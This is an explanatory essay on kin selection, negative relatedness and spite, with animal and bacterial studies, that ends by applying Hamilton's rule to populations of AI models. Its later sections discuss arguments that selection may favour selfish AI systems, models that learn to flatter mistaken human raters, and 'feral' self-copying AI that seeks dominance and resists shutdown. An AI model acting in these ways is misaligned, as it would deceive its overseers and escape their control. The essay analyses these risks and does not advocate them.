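In 1994, David Queller argued that Hamilton's rule still gives the right condition in viscous populations if we measure relatedness against the local competitive neighbourhood, which he called the economic neighbourhood. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) describes it as a group with zero-sum competition for access to the next generation.

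Individuals born in the same place can belong to different economic neighbourhoods. Fig wasps develop inside figs. In many species the males are wingless and mate only in the fig where they hatched, so they compete with the other males there. The females fly away to lay their eggs and compete mostly with females from other trees. An extra son therefore takes many of his matings from his brothers, while an extra daughter displaces mainly strangers.

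This should lead mothers to produce more daughters than sons. For species in which both sexes have two copies of each gene, West, Pen and Griffin give the expected proportion of sons as (N − 1)/2N in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*, where N is the number of mothers laying eggs in one patch. The proportion is 0.25 with two mothers and 0.45 with ten. Many insects and mites whose males compete locally do produce mostly daughters, and the bias is weaker in species where some males leave to mate elsewhere.

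Competition is often neither completely local nor completely global. Frank's 1998 book *Foundations of Social Evolution* handles these cases with a number, a, for the fraction of competition that is local. If neighbours have a relatedness of r when we measure it against the whole population, a fraction a of the displaced individuals are neighbours and the rest are strangers, so Q̂ is a × r. Hamilton's rule becomes

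r × (b − a(b − c)) > c

Suppose the benefit is five times the cost. When all competition is global, a is 0 and r has to exceed 0.2. When half of it is local, r has to exceed 1/3. When all of it is local, r has to exceed 1, which is impossible, so altruism can't evolve.

### Fighting between male fig wasps

Researchers could test the fully local case in male fig wasps. Males of some species have armoured bodies and huge mandibles and tear off one another's limbs and heads, while males of other species never fight. Hamilton had expected less fighting in species whose males are more closely related. But West and colleagues point out that the males in a fig compete only with one another, so any advantage one relative gains comes, on average, at the expense of another who is equally related. Relatedness should then have no effect on fighting.

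In 2001, Stuart West and colleagues compared the injuries of males in 25 species of fig wasp, collected from seven species of Malaysian fig. They scored each wound, from 0.5 for a lost antenna to 8 for a lost head, and added up each male's scores, capping the total at 8. The average ranged from 0.05 in the most peaceful species to 5.5 in the most violent. They estimated relatedness from the proportion of males in each species, because when fewer mothers lay eggs in a fig, the offspring are more closely related and a larger share of them are daughters. Since closely related species may resemble each other because of shared ancestry, they used an evolutionary tree based on DNA to reduce the data to 16 independent comparisons.

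Relatedness explained only 6% of the variation in average injuries, which could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The number of females that developed in a fig explained 28% (p = 0.03), and fighting was worse where there were fewer females to compete for. The pattern was the same but weaker for the proportion of males severely injured (17%, p = 0.10).

The result fits the theory, but sixteen comparisons and an indirect measure of relatedness aren't enough to rule out a modest effect. In *Fighting in fig wasps*, Cook, Reuter and colleagues list other possible explanations, including that brothers rarely end up in the same fig or that males can't recognise their kin. The comparison between species doesn't depend on recognition, because males in a species with high average relatedness could evolve to be gentler to everyone. But if males in the violent species rarely meet their brothers, we can learn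 less from their fighting about how kin selection works between brothers.

### Cooperation in bacteria

A stronger test would change relatedness and the scale of competition separately. This is difficult in wild animals because limited dispersal both raises relatedness and makes competition more local. In 2004, Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling did it in the laboratory with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. When iron is scarce, these bacteria release molecules called siderophores that collect it. Making siderophores uses resources the cell could put into growth, but other cells nearby can use the iron. The researchers used a normal strain that makes a green siderophore (the cooperators) and a mutant that doesn't make it (the cheats). Cooperator colonies were green and cheat colonies were white, so they were easy to count.

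Each population consisted of twelve tubes. For high relatedness, the researchers started each tube with a single clone, so cooperators grew only with cooperators and cheats with cheats. For low relatedness, they started each tube with two clones, which allowed cheats to use the cooperators' siderophores.

They controlled the scale of competition by choosing which bacteria started the next round. For global competition, they mixed the contents of all twelve tubes and picked colonies at random, so tubes that had grown more bacteria contributed more. For local competition, they took the same number of colonies from every tube. A tube of cooperators might grow much better than a tube of cheats, but it still contributed no more colonies to the next round.

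The experiment had four replicates of each of the four combinations. Each replicate began with equal numbers of cooperators and cheats and went through six rounds of growth, about 42 generations. Cooperators did better with high relatedness and with global competition (p < 0.0001 for each). Relatedness made less difference when competition was more local (p = 0.019), as Frank's version of the rule predicts. Together, these effects explained 94% of the variation in the final proportion of cooperators. Cooperators became significantly more common only when high relatedness was combined with global competition. Cheats became more common in two of the other combinations, and the proportions did not change significantly in the fourth.

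This experiment is better evidence than the fig wasps because the researchers set relatedness and competition independently and could watch the population evolve. They also confirmed that making siderophores put bacteria at a disadvantage when iron was plentiful and helped them when it was scarce. The experiment doesn't show how local competition usually is outside the laboratory, where most patches receive at least some migrants.

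### Does the choice of reference change the prediction?

Patel and colleagues show that the predicted direction of selection is the same whether we weight a behaviour's effects by absolute similarity or by relatedness measured against any reference population. This appears to contradict the discussion so far, which suggests that measuring relatedness against the wrong population gives the wrong answer.

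The effects sum to zero, so subtracting the same amount from everyone's similarity to the actor subtracts that amount times zero from the total. To get relatedness, we also divide by 1 minus the average. This number is positive, so dividing by it changes the size of the total but not its sign.

Suppose five full siblings compete for a fixed number of places. One gives up an offspring so that another can have three more. That makes two extra offspring, and the five siblings lose places to them equally, at 0.4 each. After competition, the actor has lost 1.4, the recipient has gained 2.6, and the other three siblings have lost 1.2 between them. We can now measure relatedness in three ways:

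| Whose average similarity counts as zero | Relatedness of a sibling | Sum of all weighted effects |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers living elsewhere | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| The actor's four siblings | 0 | −1.4 |
| All five siblings, including the actor | −0.25 | −1.75 |

In the first row, the sum is −1.4 + 0.5 × 2.6 − 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.7. All three sums are negative, so selection opposes the behaviour whichever reference population we use. In the last row, the siblings' relatedness is negative only because the actor's perfect similarity to itself raises the average. The choice of reference population can affect whether biologists classify a harmful act as selfish or spiteful, but not whether the act evolves.

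If we take the family-tree value of 0.5, the original cost of 1 and the original benefit of 3, we get 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, and wrongly predict that the behaviour will spread. The error comes from leaving out the places that all five siblings lose to the extra offspring, not from the family-tree value itself.

Measuring relatedness against the competitors avoids this because it gives those who lose places an average relatedness of zero. Their losses then add nothing to the sum, so we need to consider only the actor and the recipient. We still have to know who the competitors are, and for AI systems they might include humans.

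## What does it mean to be less related than average?

In 1964 Hamilton thought that natural selection could not favour spite, which lowers the lifetime reproduction of both the actor and the recipient. *Spite* (Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2001) reports that he had changed his mind by 1970, after discussions with George Price. If the average competitor has a relatedness of 0, anyone less similar to the actor than average has a negative relatedness. In Hamilton's rule, RB > C, harm makes B negative. If R is also negative, RB is positive and may exceed the cost C.

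Two individuals can have negative relatedness and still be almost identical. If the recipient's genes match the actor's at 99.5% of positions in the genome and the average competitor's match at 99.6%, R is −0.1/0.4, or −0.25. Harming this recipient can make the actor's alleles more common, because the places in the population that the recipient loses go to individuals who are more likely to carry those alleles. Two AI models with much the same training data could also have negative relatedness, if the models they compete with are even more similar to the actor.

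### How much harm repays the cost?

Krupp and Maciejewski give two examples in which an actor harms a non-relative, so Q is 0. In one, the actor lives among close kin, and its competitors' average similarity to it is 0.8. The formula from the previous section gives R = (0 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = −4, so selection favours the harm as long as the actor loses less than four times what the recipient loses. In the other example, the competitors' average similarity is only 0.2, so R is −0.25, and selection favours the harm only if the actor loses less than a quarter of what the recipient loses.

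Suppose the actor gives up three offspring to destroy one offspring of an unrelated recipient, which frees four places. If competitors whose similarity to the actor is 0.8 fill them, the four places are worth 3.2 to the actor's genes, slightly more than the three offspring. If the competitors' similarity is 0.2 and the recipient is just as unrelated as before, the places are worth only 0.8, which is a large net loss for the actor's genes.

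The relatedness of a non-relative falls towards minus infinity as the competitors' similarity approaches 1. But in Krupp and Maciejewski's island model, harm that reduces the actor's fitness more than the victim's can evolve only when neither individual has wings and the actor can tell that the victim isn't kin.

Strongly negative relatedness is probably uncommon among ordinary relatives and strangers. Foster and colleagues point out that non-kin usually far outnumber the kin an animal can identify, so a non-relative is very close to the population average. Suppose 1,000 individuals could take a victim's place and ten of them are the actor's full siblings. Their average similarity to the actor is 0.005, so the victim's relatedness is about −0.005, and the harm has to be at least 199 times the cost. If there are only 20 such individuals and ten are siblings, the victim's relatedness is −1/3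 and the harm has to be only three times the cost.

### Harming one individual to help another

E. O. Wilson gave a different explanation of spite in 1975, arguing that it can evolve if a relative of the actor benefits enough from the harm to a third party. Honeybee workers seem to fit this description. They can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers eat most of these eggs, which biologists call worker policing. A worker's relatedness to another worker's son is 0.15 on average, compared with 0.25 to the queen's son. If the colony raises one of the queen's sons for every worker's son that dies, policing increases the number of copies of the policing worker's genes. She gives up almost no reproduction of her own by policing, because she is effectively sterile.

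Foster and colleagues treat Wilson's mechanism as separate from Hamilton's, but Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter disagree in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism*. In a population of constant size, a costly act that lowers some individuals' reproduction must raise that of others. If selection favours the act, those who gain are more similar to the actor than those who lose. We can therefore describe the same behaviour as spite towards the victims or as altruism towards the beneficiaries, and Hamilton's rule gives the same result either way.

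Lehmann and colleagues seem right about selection. But the words are still useful for describing what an animal does, since feeding a sister and killing her rival are different behaviours that may need different abilities.

### Is harming at random spiteful?

Hamilton measured similarity against the whole population, including the actor. Suppose a population has N members, and the actor's average similarity to the others is Q. Its average similarity to the whole population is then

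Q̄ = 1/N + Q × (N − 1)/N

Putting this into R = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄) gives

R = −1/(N − 1)

Q cancels out, so the result is the same whether the others are strangers or siblings. R is −0.25 with five individuals, as it was for the five siblings in the previous section, and −0.01 with 101.

Hamilton and several later biologists concluded that indiscriminate spite could evolve in a small enough population. With five individuals, the formula implies that selection favours harming a random neighbour if the neighbour loses more than four times as much fitness as the actor does.

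Patel and colleagues accept the arithmetic but argue that such behaviour is selfish. Suppose one of the five gives up one of its offspring and destroys five of the others'. This frees six places, which all five individuals are equally likely to fill, so each gains 1.2 offspring on average. The actor gave up only one, so it has a net gain of 0.2. If it destroys only four, it gets back one on average and breaks even, as the relatedness of −0.25 predicts. The formula gives the correct threshold, but it makes the actor's own gain look like a benefit to its kin.

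Patel and colleagues avoid this by treating the actor, its victims and the other beneficiaries as three separate groups. If the actor chooses victims at random, they are on average as similar to it as the other beneficiaries are, so R is 0 and harming can evolve only if the actor itself gains. Spite therefore requires the actor to direct harm at individuals less similar to it than those who benefit.

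Patel and colleagues apply this to a model from around 1980 of "super-territories", which are larger than an animal needs and which some biologists had explained as spite. In the model, a larger territory takes resources from neighbours but also lowers the owner's fertility. The best territory size is inversely proportional to population size. Patel and colleagues get the same result as the original model. But neighbours are never less similar to the owner than animals elsewhere are, so their relatedness to the owner is never negative. Large territories evolve in the model because the owner's offspring face less competition.

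Part of this dispute is about how to define spite. Krupp argued in 2013 that biologists should classify harm by its immediate effects on the actor and victim, before counting any change in competition. Under that definition, harming at random can still count as spite. Patel and colleagues' classification seems more useful because we can use it to decide what to look for in nature. If an animal that harms others can't recognise less similar individuals, we should look for a benefit to the animal or its offspring.

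Whether harm is selfish or spiteful can also depend on how many offspring leave their birthplace. In a model by Lehmann and colleagues, parents breed on small patches, and young animals attack only those from other patches. Suppose each patch has five parents, and an attacker loses 0.15 for each unit of harm it inflicts. The model's formulas imply that if fewer than about 19% of the young leave, the attackers' parent ends up with more surviving offspring, so Lehmann and colleagues would call the harm selfish. Between about 19% and 35%, the harm is spiteful, because the parent ends up with fewer surviving offspring but the behaviour still spreads by benefiting related parents on the same patch. If more than 35% leave, too many of the freed places go to non-relatives and the behaviour dies out.

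Hamilton thought that many apparent cases of spite were selfish. A male bowerbird that wrecks another male's bower has one fewer rival for mates. Shortly before they turn into pupae, some mosquito larvae kill their neighbours without eating them, but those neighbours might otherwise have eaten the helpless pupae. Later benefits like these are hard to rule out in long-lived animals. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* gives this as one reason why known examples of evolutionary spite are extraordinarily rare.

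Negative relatedness may not be the only cause of costly harm, either. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021) find in a model that such harm can emerge when individuals' behaviour and their network of partners change together. They argue that explanations based on negative relatedness miss important features of this process.

### Recognising the allele itself

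An actor can find victims that are much less related to it if it can tell who carries a particular allele. Biologists call a gene that allows this a green beard, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them help others who have one. In the red fire ant, workers that carry one allele of the gene *Gp-9* kill queens that lack that allele. The workers are sterile, so they lose no offspring of their own by killing.

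Foster and colleagues use a simplified model in which each animal has one copy of the gene. Every actor carries the spiteful allele and no victim does, so if the allele's frequency is p, a victim's relatedness is

R = (0 − p) / (1 − p)

The victim's relatedness is −0.25 when 20% of the population carries the allele and −4 when 80% does. These values match those in Krupp and Maciejewski's examples because the chance that a random competitor carries the allele replaces the competitor's overall similarity. A victim's relatedness therefore changes as the allele spreads, unlike a full sibling's.

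If the cost to the actor is 1 and the harm is 4, Hamilton's rule requires p to be greater than 1/5. A costly green beard of this kind therefore can't spread when rare in a well-mixed population, because most of the places it frees go to non-carriers. The fire ants' sterility removes this obstacle, though other things also affect selection on the gene, including the death of ants with two copies of the spiteful version.

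### Why harming should peak at intermediate relatedness

When competition is local and actors can recognise kin, we should expect the most harming in groups with an intermediate proportion of the actor's kin. A victim's relatedness to the actor becomes more negative as kin make up more of the competition, but groups of close relatives contain few non-relatives to harm. In a group with almost no kin, there are plenty of victims, but harming them mostly benefits other non-relatives.

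We can see this with a strain of bacteria that makes a toxin and is immune to it. Suppose making the toxin reduces the strain's own growth by 1%, and the toxin reduces other cells' growth by up to 10%, in proportion to the strain's share of the group. If the strain makes up half the group, the other cells lose 5% and the group loses 3% on average. The toxin-makers lose only 1%, so they are two percentage points ahead of the average.

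| Toxin-makers' share of the group | Average loss of growth in the group | Toxin-makers' lead if all competition is local | Toxin-makers' lead if 70% of competition is local |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 0 | −0.3 |
| 50% | 3.0% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 1.8% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 1.0% | 0 | −0.3 |

The leads are in percentage points. In the last column, cells elsewhere make up 30% of the competition and the toxin doesn't affect them, so the strain gains less from weakening its neighbours.

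If the toxin-making strain is rare in the wider population, its share of a group equals a toxin-maker's average relatedness to that group, measured against the wider population, so the first column can also be read as average relatedness. A victim's relatedness to a toxin-maker, measured against the group, falls from about −0.11 in the first row to −9 in the third, but the toxin-makers' lead is greatest when they make up about half the group.

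### Bacteria that poison their competitors

Many bacteria make toxins called bacteriocins, which kill other strains. Cells that carry the same toxin gene survive because they inherit an immunity gene with it. A *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cell bursts when it releases its toxin, so the cell itself can't benefit later.

In *Spite versus cheats*, Inglis, Brown and Buckling (2012) tested the predicted peak with this species. They grew a toxin-making strain with a strain that the toxin kills, at seven starting proportions from 0.1% to 99.9%, and counted both strains after 96 hours. They repeated this with a mutant of the toxin-maker that lacked the toxin gene, to separate the toxin's effect from other differences between the strains.

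The toxin-makers did best at intermediate proportions, and a curve fitted the results significantly better than a straight line (p < 0.001). The mutant showed no such peak, but it did slightly worse as its starting proportion rose, which the model hadn't predicted. Inglis and colleagues suggest that the competing strains may have used slightly different resources.

They then replaced the susceptible strain with mutants that made much less of the iron-collecting siderophores. These cheats were still susceptible to the toxin but could use the toxin-makers' siderophores. The toxin-makers now did well at both intermediate and high proportions, and a curve no longer fit the data significantly better than a straight line. This result matches a model that Inglis and colleagues had extended to include cooperation, but not the simple prediction. When toxin-makers are common, the group has more siderophores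 and grows faster, so the fixed loss of fitness from making the toxin matters less. Cheating can also reduce the toxin-makers' share from high to intermediate, where the toxin is more useful.

The effect on infected animals changed too. A 2009 experiment had found that infections did the least damage when toxin-makers were at intermediate proportions, presumably because more of the bacteria were killing one another. In the 2012 experiment, Inglis and colleagues injected waxmoth caterpillars with mixtures of 1%, 50% or 99% toxin-makers and the rest cheats. The caterpillars survived longer with 1% or 50% than with 99%, but survival did not differ significantly between 1% and 50%.

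These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism because the researchers set the proportions and could remove the toxin gene. They don't show how often bacteria meet the right mixture of kin and competitors outside the laboratory.

### Soldier larvae in wasps

Some parasitic wasps lay eggs inside caterpillars, and each egg divides into many genetically identical larvae. A few become sterile soldiers that attack larvae from other eggs in the same caterpillar. The soldiers can't gain offspring by killing, but the other larvae from their own egg get more of the limited food.

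Lehmann and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Giron, Dunn, Hardy and Strand that found, as its title puts it, that soldiers' aggression "correlates with kinship but not resource competition". The link with kinship supports the idea that soldiers discriminate. The lack of a link with resource competition is less expected, since killing rivals should be worth more when food is short. Soldiers may respond to signs of kinship but not to the amount of food, or competition inside a caterpillar may usually be severe enough to make attacking worthwhile.

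The soldiers and the toxin-making bacteria look spiteful if we count each larva or cell as an individual. Lehmann and colleagues instead treat a clone, meaning all the descendants of one founder, as a single unit. On this view, a clone that sacrifices some of its members to beat another clone is selfish, because the clone as a whole leaves more descendants.

### Fighting among spider mites

In *Male–male aggression peaks at intermediate relatedness in a social spider mite* (2013), Sato, Egas and colleagues looked for the predicted peak in natural populations of *Stigmaeopsis miscanthi*, a mite that lives in silk nests on Chinese silver grass. Males defend the nest's young against predators, but they also kill one another to monopolise the females.

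Relatedness in these nests should depend on how harsh the winter was. Females hibernate but males don't, so a hard winter kills most of the males. A female that hasn't mated by then lays eggs that develop into sons and mates with one of them to produce daughters, which makes the nest highly inbred. After a mild winter, she can mate with a surviving male from elsewhere, which lowers relatedness in the nest.

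The researchers collected mites from 25 sites in Korea, southern Japan and Taiwan. They put two males from the same population that weren't siblings in a nest and recorded whether one died within five days, repeating this 29 to 35 times for each population. They also measured the males' front legs, because males with longer front legs usually win fights, and estimated each site's winter temperature from its latitude and altitude.

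Killing was most common where winters were intermediate. The fitted curve peaks at an average winter minimum of about 9°C, where one male died in slightly over half the trials. A curve fit the killings much better than a straight line (p < 0.001), and the length of the front legs followed a similar pattern (p < 0.01). Earlier studies of this mite found only that fighting declined as winters became harsher, but they covered a narrow range of fairly high relatedness.

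This is weaker evidence for kin selection than the shape of the curve suggests. Sato and colleagues used winter temperature in place of relatedness, which they didn't measure, and many other things differ between Korea and Taiwan. They also treated the 25 populations as independent, whereas the fig wasp researchers corrected for shared ancestry. An earlier experiment found no evidence that males of this species recognise kin, although males of a related species do. And because every trial used non-siblings, the results don't show whether males spare their brothers.

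Even if relatedness causes the peak, the killing may not be spite, because a male that kills his rival can keep the females for himself. Sato and colleagues say researchers still need to measure the costs and benefits to both males.

The study of 25 fig wasp species found no clear relationship between relatedness and injuries. The models that predict a peak came later, and a trend that rises and then falls can look flat when fitted with a straight line. Sato and colleagues offer another reason why the wasps might differ from the mites. Male mites that kill a neighbour lose help against predators, and this loss matters more if the nest contains their kin, while male fig wasps have no enemies inside the fig to fight together. Patel and colleagues consider the wasps' fighting extreme selfishness if the males don't discriminate between kin and non-kin. The fighting becomes much more intense when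 a fig contains fewer males, as their model predicts, because each survivor then gains a larger share of what a dead rival leaves behind.

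## Can Hamilton's rule apply to AI systems at all?

The derivation of Hamilton's rule from the Price equation requires that the members of a population differ in some inherited trait, and that their behaviour towards one another affects how many copies each of them leaves. It doesn't require that they have DNA or be alive.

Suppose a company runs many coding agents, AI models that write and test software with little supervision. One version spends part of its time fixing other agents' mistakes. Each month the company makes more copies of the agents that finished the most tasks and shuts down the rest. An agent that fixes others' mistakes is then copied less, and the agents it helps are copied more, so c is the number of copies it loses and b is the number they gain. If the versions differed only in speed and didn't affect one another, natural selection could still act on them, but b would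 be zero.

The copies also have to keep the trait. AI developers often change a model before they copy it, so we can't assume that the second term of the Price equation is zero, as the earlier derivation did. Suppose selection raises the share of helpers from 50% to 60%, and the developer then retrains every agent, which makes a fifth of the helpers stop helping. The share ends up at 48%, so helping becomes rarer even though Hamilton's rule correctly predicts the effect of selection.

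### What would AI systems inherit?

A model's weights are the closest thing it has to a genome. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among about two million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They found that models in the same family resemble one another significantly. But they measured resemblance from metadata and developers' published descriptions of their models, which may not reflect how a model treats other models.

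Developers can also merge the weights of several models, so a model can have more than one parent. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) applies population genetics to generations of models.

Traits can also pass between AI systems that don't share weights. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that developers who train a model from scratch still reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Models can also imitate earlier models or learn from data those models produced, and may pick up their habits. And a developer can copy a successful prompt (the written instructions a model receives before it starts work) from one model to a completely different one.

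Any of these can count as inheritance under the Price equation, which only requires later versions to resemble earlier ones. But a habit that comes from a prompt can have a different history from one that comes from the weights, so the same two agents can have a different relatedness for each habit.

### Which resemblance counts?

In the formula r = cov(p′, p)/var(p), p stands for the inherited feature that causes the behaviour. Suppose a company runs coding agents in pairs, and both agents in a pair have identical weights. The company gives a random half of all the agents a prompt that makes them help their partner. An agent with the helping prompt is no more likely than any other to have a partner with that prompt, so r is 0.

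If the baseline is two copies, and helping has a cost of one copy and a benefit of three, then agents with the helping prompt leave 2.5 copies on average and the others leave 3.5. The helping prompt becomes rarer even though every helper is helping an exact copy of its own model. If the company instead gives both agents in a pair the same prompt, r is 1, and helpers leave four copies while the others leave two. This would be true even if the two agents in each pair came from different developers.

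Biologists can often ignore this distinction, since a full sibling's expected r is the same for every gene. AI systems may often be more like the green-beard fire ants, because developers can change a model's prompt, weights and training data separately.

Comparing all of two models' weights can mislead us about how similarly the models behave. Fine-tuning may change the weights only slightly and still turn a helpful model into an unhelpful one. Swapping two units in one layer of a neural network, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Overall similarity between language models therefore doesn't give us relatedness, r, unless it tracks similarity in the feature that causes the behaviour.

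### Does AI development involve natural selection?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own information, often at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

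Hendrycks relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970. Individuals have to vary, later individuals have to resemble earlier ones, and some variants have to spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects many different AI agents because armies, companies and private users will adapt them to different purposes. Copying, imitation and reused designs make later agents resemble earlier ones. Accurate and cheap systems should spread faster, but so should systems that only seem useful or are hard to switch off. An agent tied into a company's daily operations is more likely to still be running in a few years than one that is easy to remove.

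On this view, some natural selection is certain and only its strength is uncertain. Hendrycks expects strong selection if AI systems change quickly, vary a lot and operate under intense economic or international competition.

Hendrycks thinks nearly all commercial AI development can already count as natural selection, even though people choose which systems to build, because competition largely determines what they choose. For example, a developer may deliberately pick a slightly less safe model because a rival would otherwise win its customers, but the result is much the same as if nobody had chosen. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing natural from artificial selection.

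The three conditions do seem easy to meet. But they only tell us that some traits will spread at the expense of others, and not which traits. Selfishness has to come from the second premise, and evidence for that comes mostly from wild organisms. (Hendrycks also claims that AI systems will favour one another as kin, which depends on whether humans belong in the reference population.)

### The comparison with domestic animals

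The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, even when people do all the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), they argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in a minimal sense to show that it applies to AI, but then draws conclusions that hold only for a second sense, blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

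Dog breeding meets all three conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or didn't breed from them. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI systems fit this definition, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. They add that a domesticated population can still be dangerous, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army could select the most lethal AI.

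Boudry and Friederich also doubt that commercial competition has to make AI more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. They accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its developers understand it less well. But developers may not need a full understanding of AI to make it safer, since breeders tamed animals long before anyone understood genetics.

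An AI system might know what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so this argument assumes what it needs to explain. Their reply seems too quick. Darwin wrote, in a passage they quote, that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and selection on visible characters can have results that nobody wanted. Hendrycks gives the example of people rewarding a model for answers they believe are true. When they are wrong, they reward the model for agreeing with their mistakes. The model doesn't need a selfish aim for this to happen, though flattery is a long way from seeking power.

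AI systems "go feral" when they copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do. Boudry and Friederich concede that if such copies varied and competed for resources over many generations, blind selection could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They agree with Hendrycks that this would be a grave danger, but they think it isn't inevitable even among feral systems, because intelligent systems might plan their own evolution.

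Domestication matters for Hamilton's rule mainly because developers determine b and c. In the first example, the company copied the agents that finished the most tasks, so fixing others' mistakes reduced an agent's own chance of being copied. Suppose the company instead copies whole teams in proportion to their total output, with each member getting an equal share of the copies. If an agent gives up one task to make a fix that saves its teammates three, everyone on the team gets more copies, including that agent. Selection then favors helping even if r is 0, and helping is no longer altruistic.

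Boudry and Friederich also argue that natural selection has less effect on AI because developers borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent. This borrowing is a serious problem for relatedness calculated from a family tree, but less of one for the regression version, which doesn't need a tree.

### Who controls the copying now?

In a 2026 paper, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make a similar distinction. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, humans control reproduction and decide what counts as success in "breeder" scenarios, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection comes from the environment. The researchers warn that AI capable of Darwinian evolution "may soon emerge". According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, such AI could inherit improvements made during a system's lifetime and wouldn't have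 to wait for useful random mutations. The researchers want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

Boudry is less worried in his reply, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), though he agrees that the debate about AI risk needs more evolutionary thinking and focuses too much on human-level intelligence. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that a form of evolution will emerge as AI systems design their successors. But it predicts that humans, at least at first, will decide which systems get computing power, and so which lineages grow.

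Both the more worried and the less worried researchers treat evolution outside human control mainly as a future possibility. Breeding seems closer to how developers make and release models today, but thousands of developers on Hugging Face each choose which models to build on for their own reasons, and nobody chooses the overall result. This resembles what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best without planning to change the breed.

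To estimate b and c for today's models, we would have to measure how a model's treatment of other models changes how often people copy it and them. We can't tell whether selection favors helping or harming other models just from the fact that people control the copying.

### Robots that evolved to share food

Researchers have tested Hamilton's rule in artificial agents by deciding in advance what the agents inherit. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated small wheeled robots that foraged in groups of eight. In each robot, 33 genes set the strengths of the 33 connections in a simple neural network. The robots earned rewards by pushing food items to a white wall. One output of the network determined whether a robot kept the reward for an item, worth c, or gave it up so that the other seven could split a reward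 of b.

Each population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations, starting from random genes. Robots that collected more reward were more likely to pass on their genes. Competition was global in the sense used earlier, because robots from all the groups competed for places in the next generation.

The researchers set relatedness (r) by cloning. For an r of 0, they put robots into groups at random, and for an r of 1, they filled each group with clones of one robot. For values in between, they mixed clones of different robots. In a group with six clones of one robot and one each of two others, 30 of the 56 ways to pick an actor and a recipient pair two clones of the same robot, so r is about 0.54. They ran 20 populations for each combination of five levels of relatedness and five ratios of cost to benefit.

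Sharing spread whenever r was greater than c/b and almost disappeared when r was smaller. When the two were equal, robots ended up sharing about half their food, as they had at the start. Sharing also varied much more between populations, as expected if only chance was changing it. The rule worked even though selection often wasn't weak. Over 40% of the mutations the researchers tested changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. However, the costs and benefits of sharing were additive by design, so the experiment doesn't help settle the dispute about non-additive effects.

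Relatedness in this experiment was relative to the population, so the r of a randomly chosen groupmate stayed at 0 even though all the robots could become very similar over 500 generations. In one treatment, an item was worth 100 times as much to the rest of the group as to the robot that found it, and robots in random groups still shared almost nothing.

*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) describes a similar experiment with pairs of robots from a population of 100. The robots evolved to help when their partner was a clone, but not when it was a random member of the population. With random partners, they helped less often than they would have by chance. The study gives random partners a relatedness of 0, so it also measures relatedness relative to the population.

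### Feeding the young in a simulated world

The robot experiments gave each robot a score and used it to choose parents. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) used no such score. Up to 2,500 agents lived on a grid of 100 by 100 squares where plants grew. Agents gained energy by eating, lost it by acting, and died when it ran out. An agent with enough energy could produce one offspring, which inherited the weights of its parent's neural network with small random changes. Agents could also give energy to a neighbour and see which nearby agents were their own offspring.

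The researchers made life harder for the young in three ways, for example by giving them less energy from each plant. In worlds where being fed seemed to extend a young agent's life more, agents fed others more and directed more of this feeding at their own offspring. The estimated benefit explained about 25% of the variation in the amount of feeding (on a log scale) and 12% in how selective it was.

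These estimates are rough. Taylor-Davies and colleagues compared how long young agents lived when others had fed them and when nobody had. An agent that dies soon after birth has had little chance to be fed, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of being fed.

In further tests, they made offspring appear at random places instead of next to their parents, and the link between benefit and feeding became much weaker. Preventing agents from recognising their offspring had a smaller effect. Living near relatives therefore mattered more than recognising them, as Hamilton had suggested it could.

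Taylor-Davies and colleagues used an absolute measure of relatedness, meaning they didn't subtract the population's average similarity. They took r between parent and offspring to be 1 − σ, where σ is the size of the random changes to the weights, which gives 0.98. The regression formula gives r = 1 for any σ, because random changes that don't depend on the parent's weights leave the covariance between parent and offspring equal to the variance among parents. The two results are almost the same here, but the absolute measure could also give a high r to two strangers in a population whose weights had become similar.

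Competition could lower the relative value. The limit of 2,500 applied to the whole world, but agents ate the plants near them, so a well-fed offspring might take food from its own siblings. Taylor-Davies and colleagues say a fuller test would need to measure how far apart agents' weights are. It would also have to identify which weights affect feeding and which agents compete.

### Rewarding agents for helping similar agents

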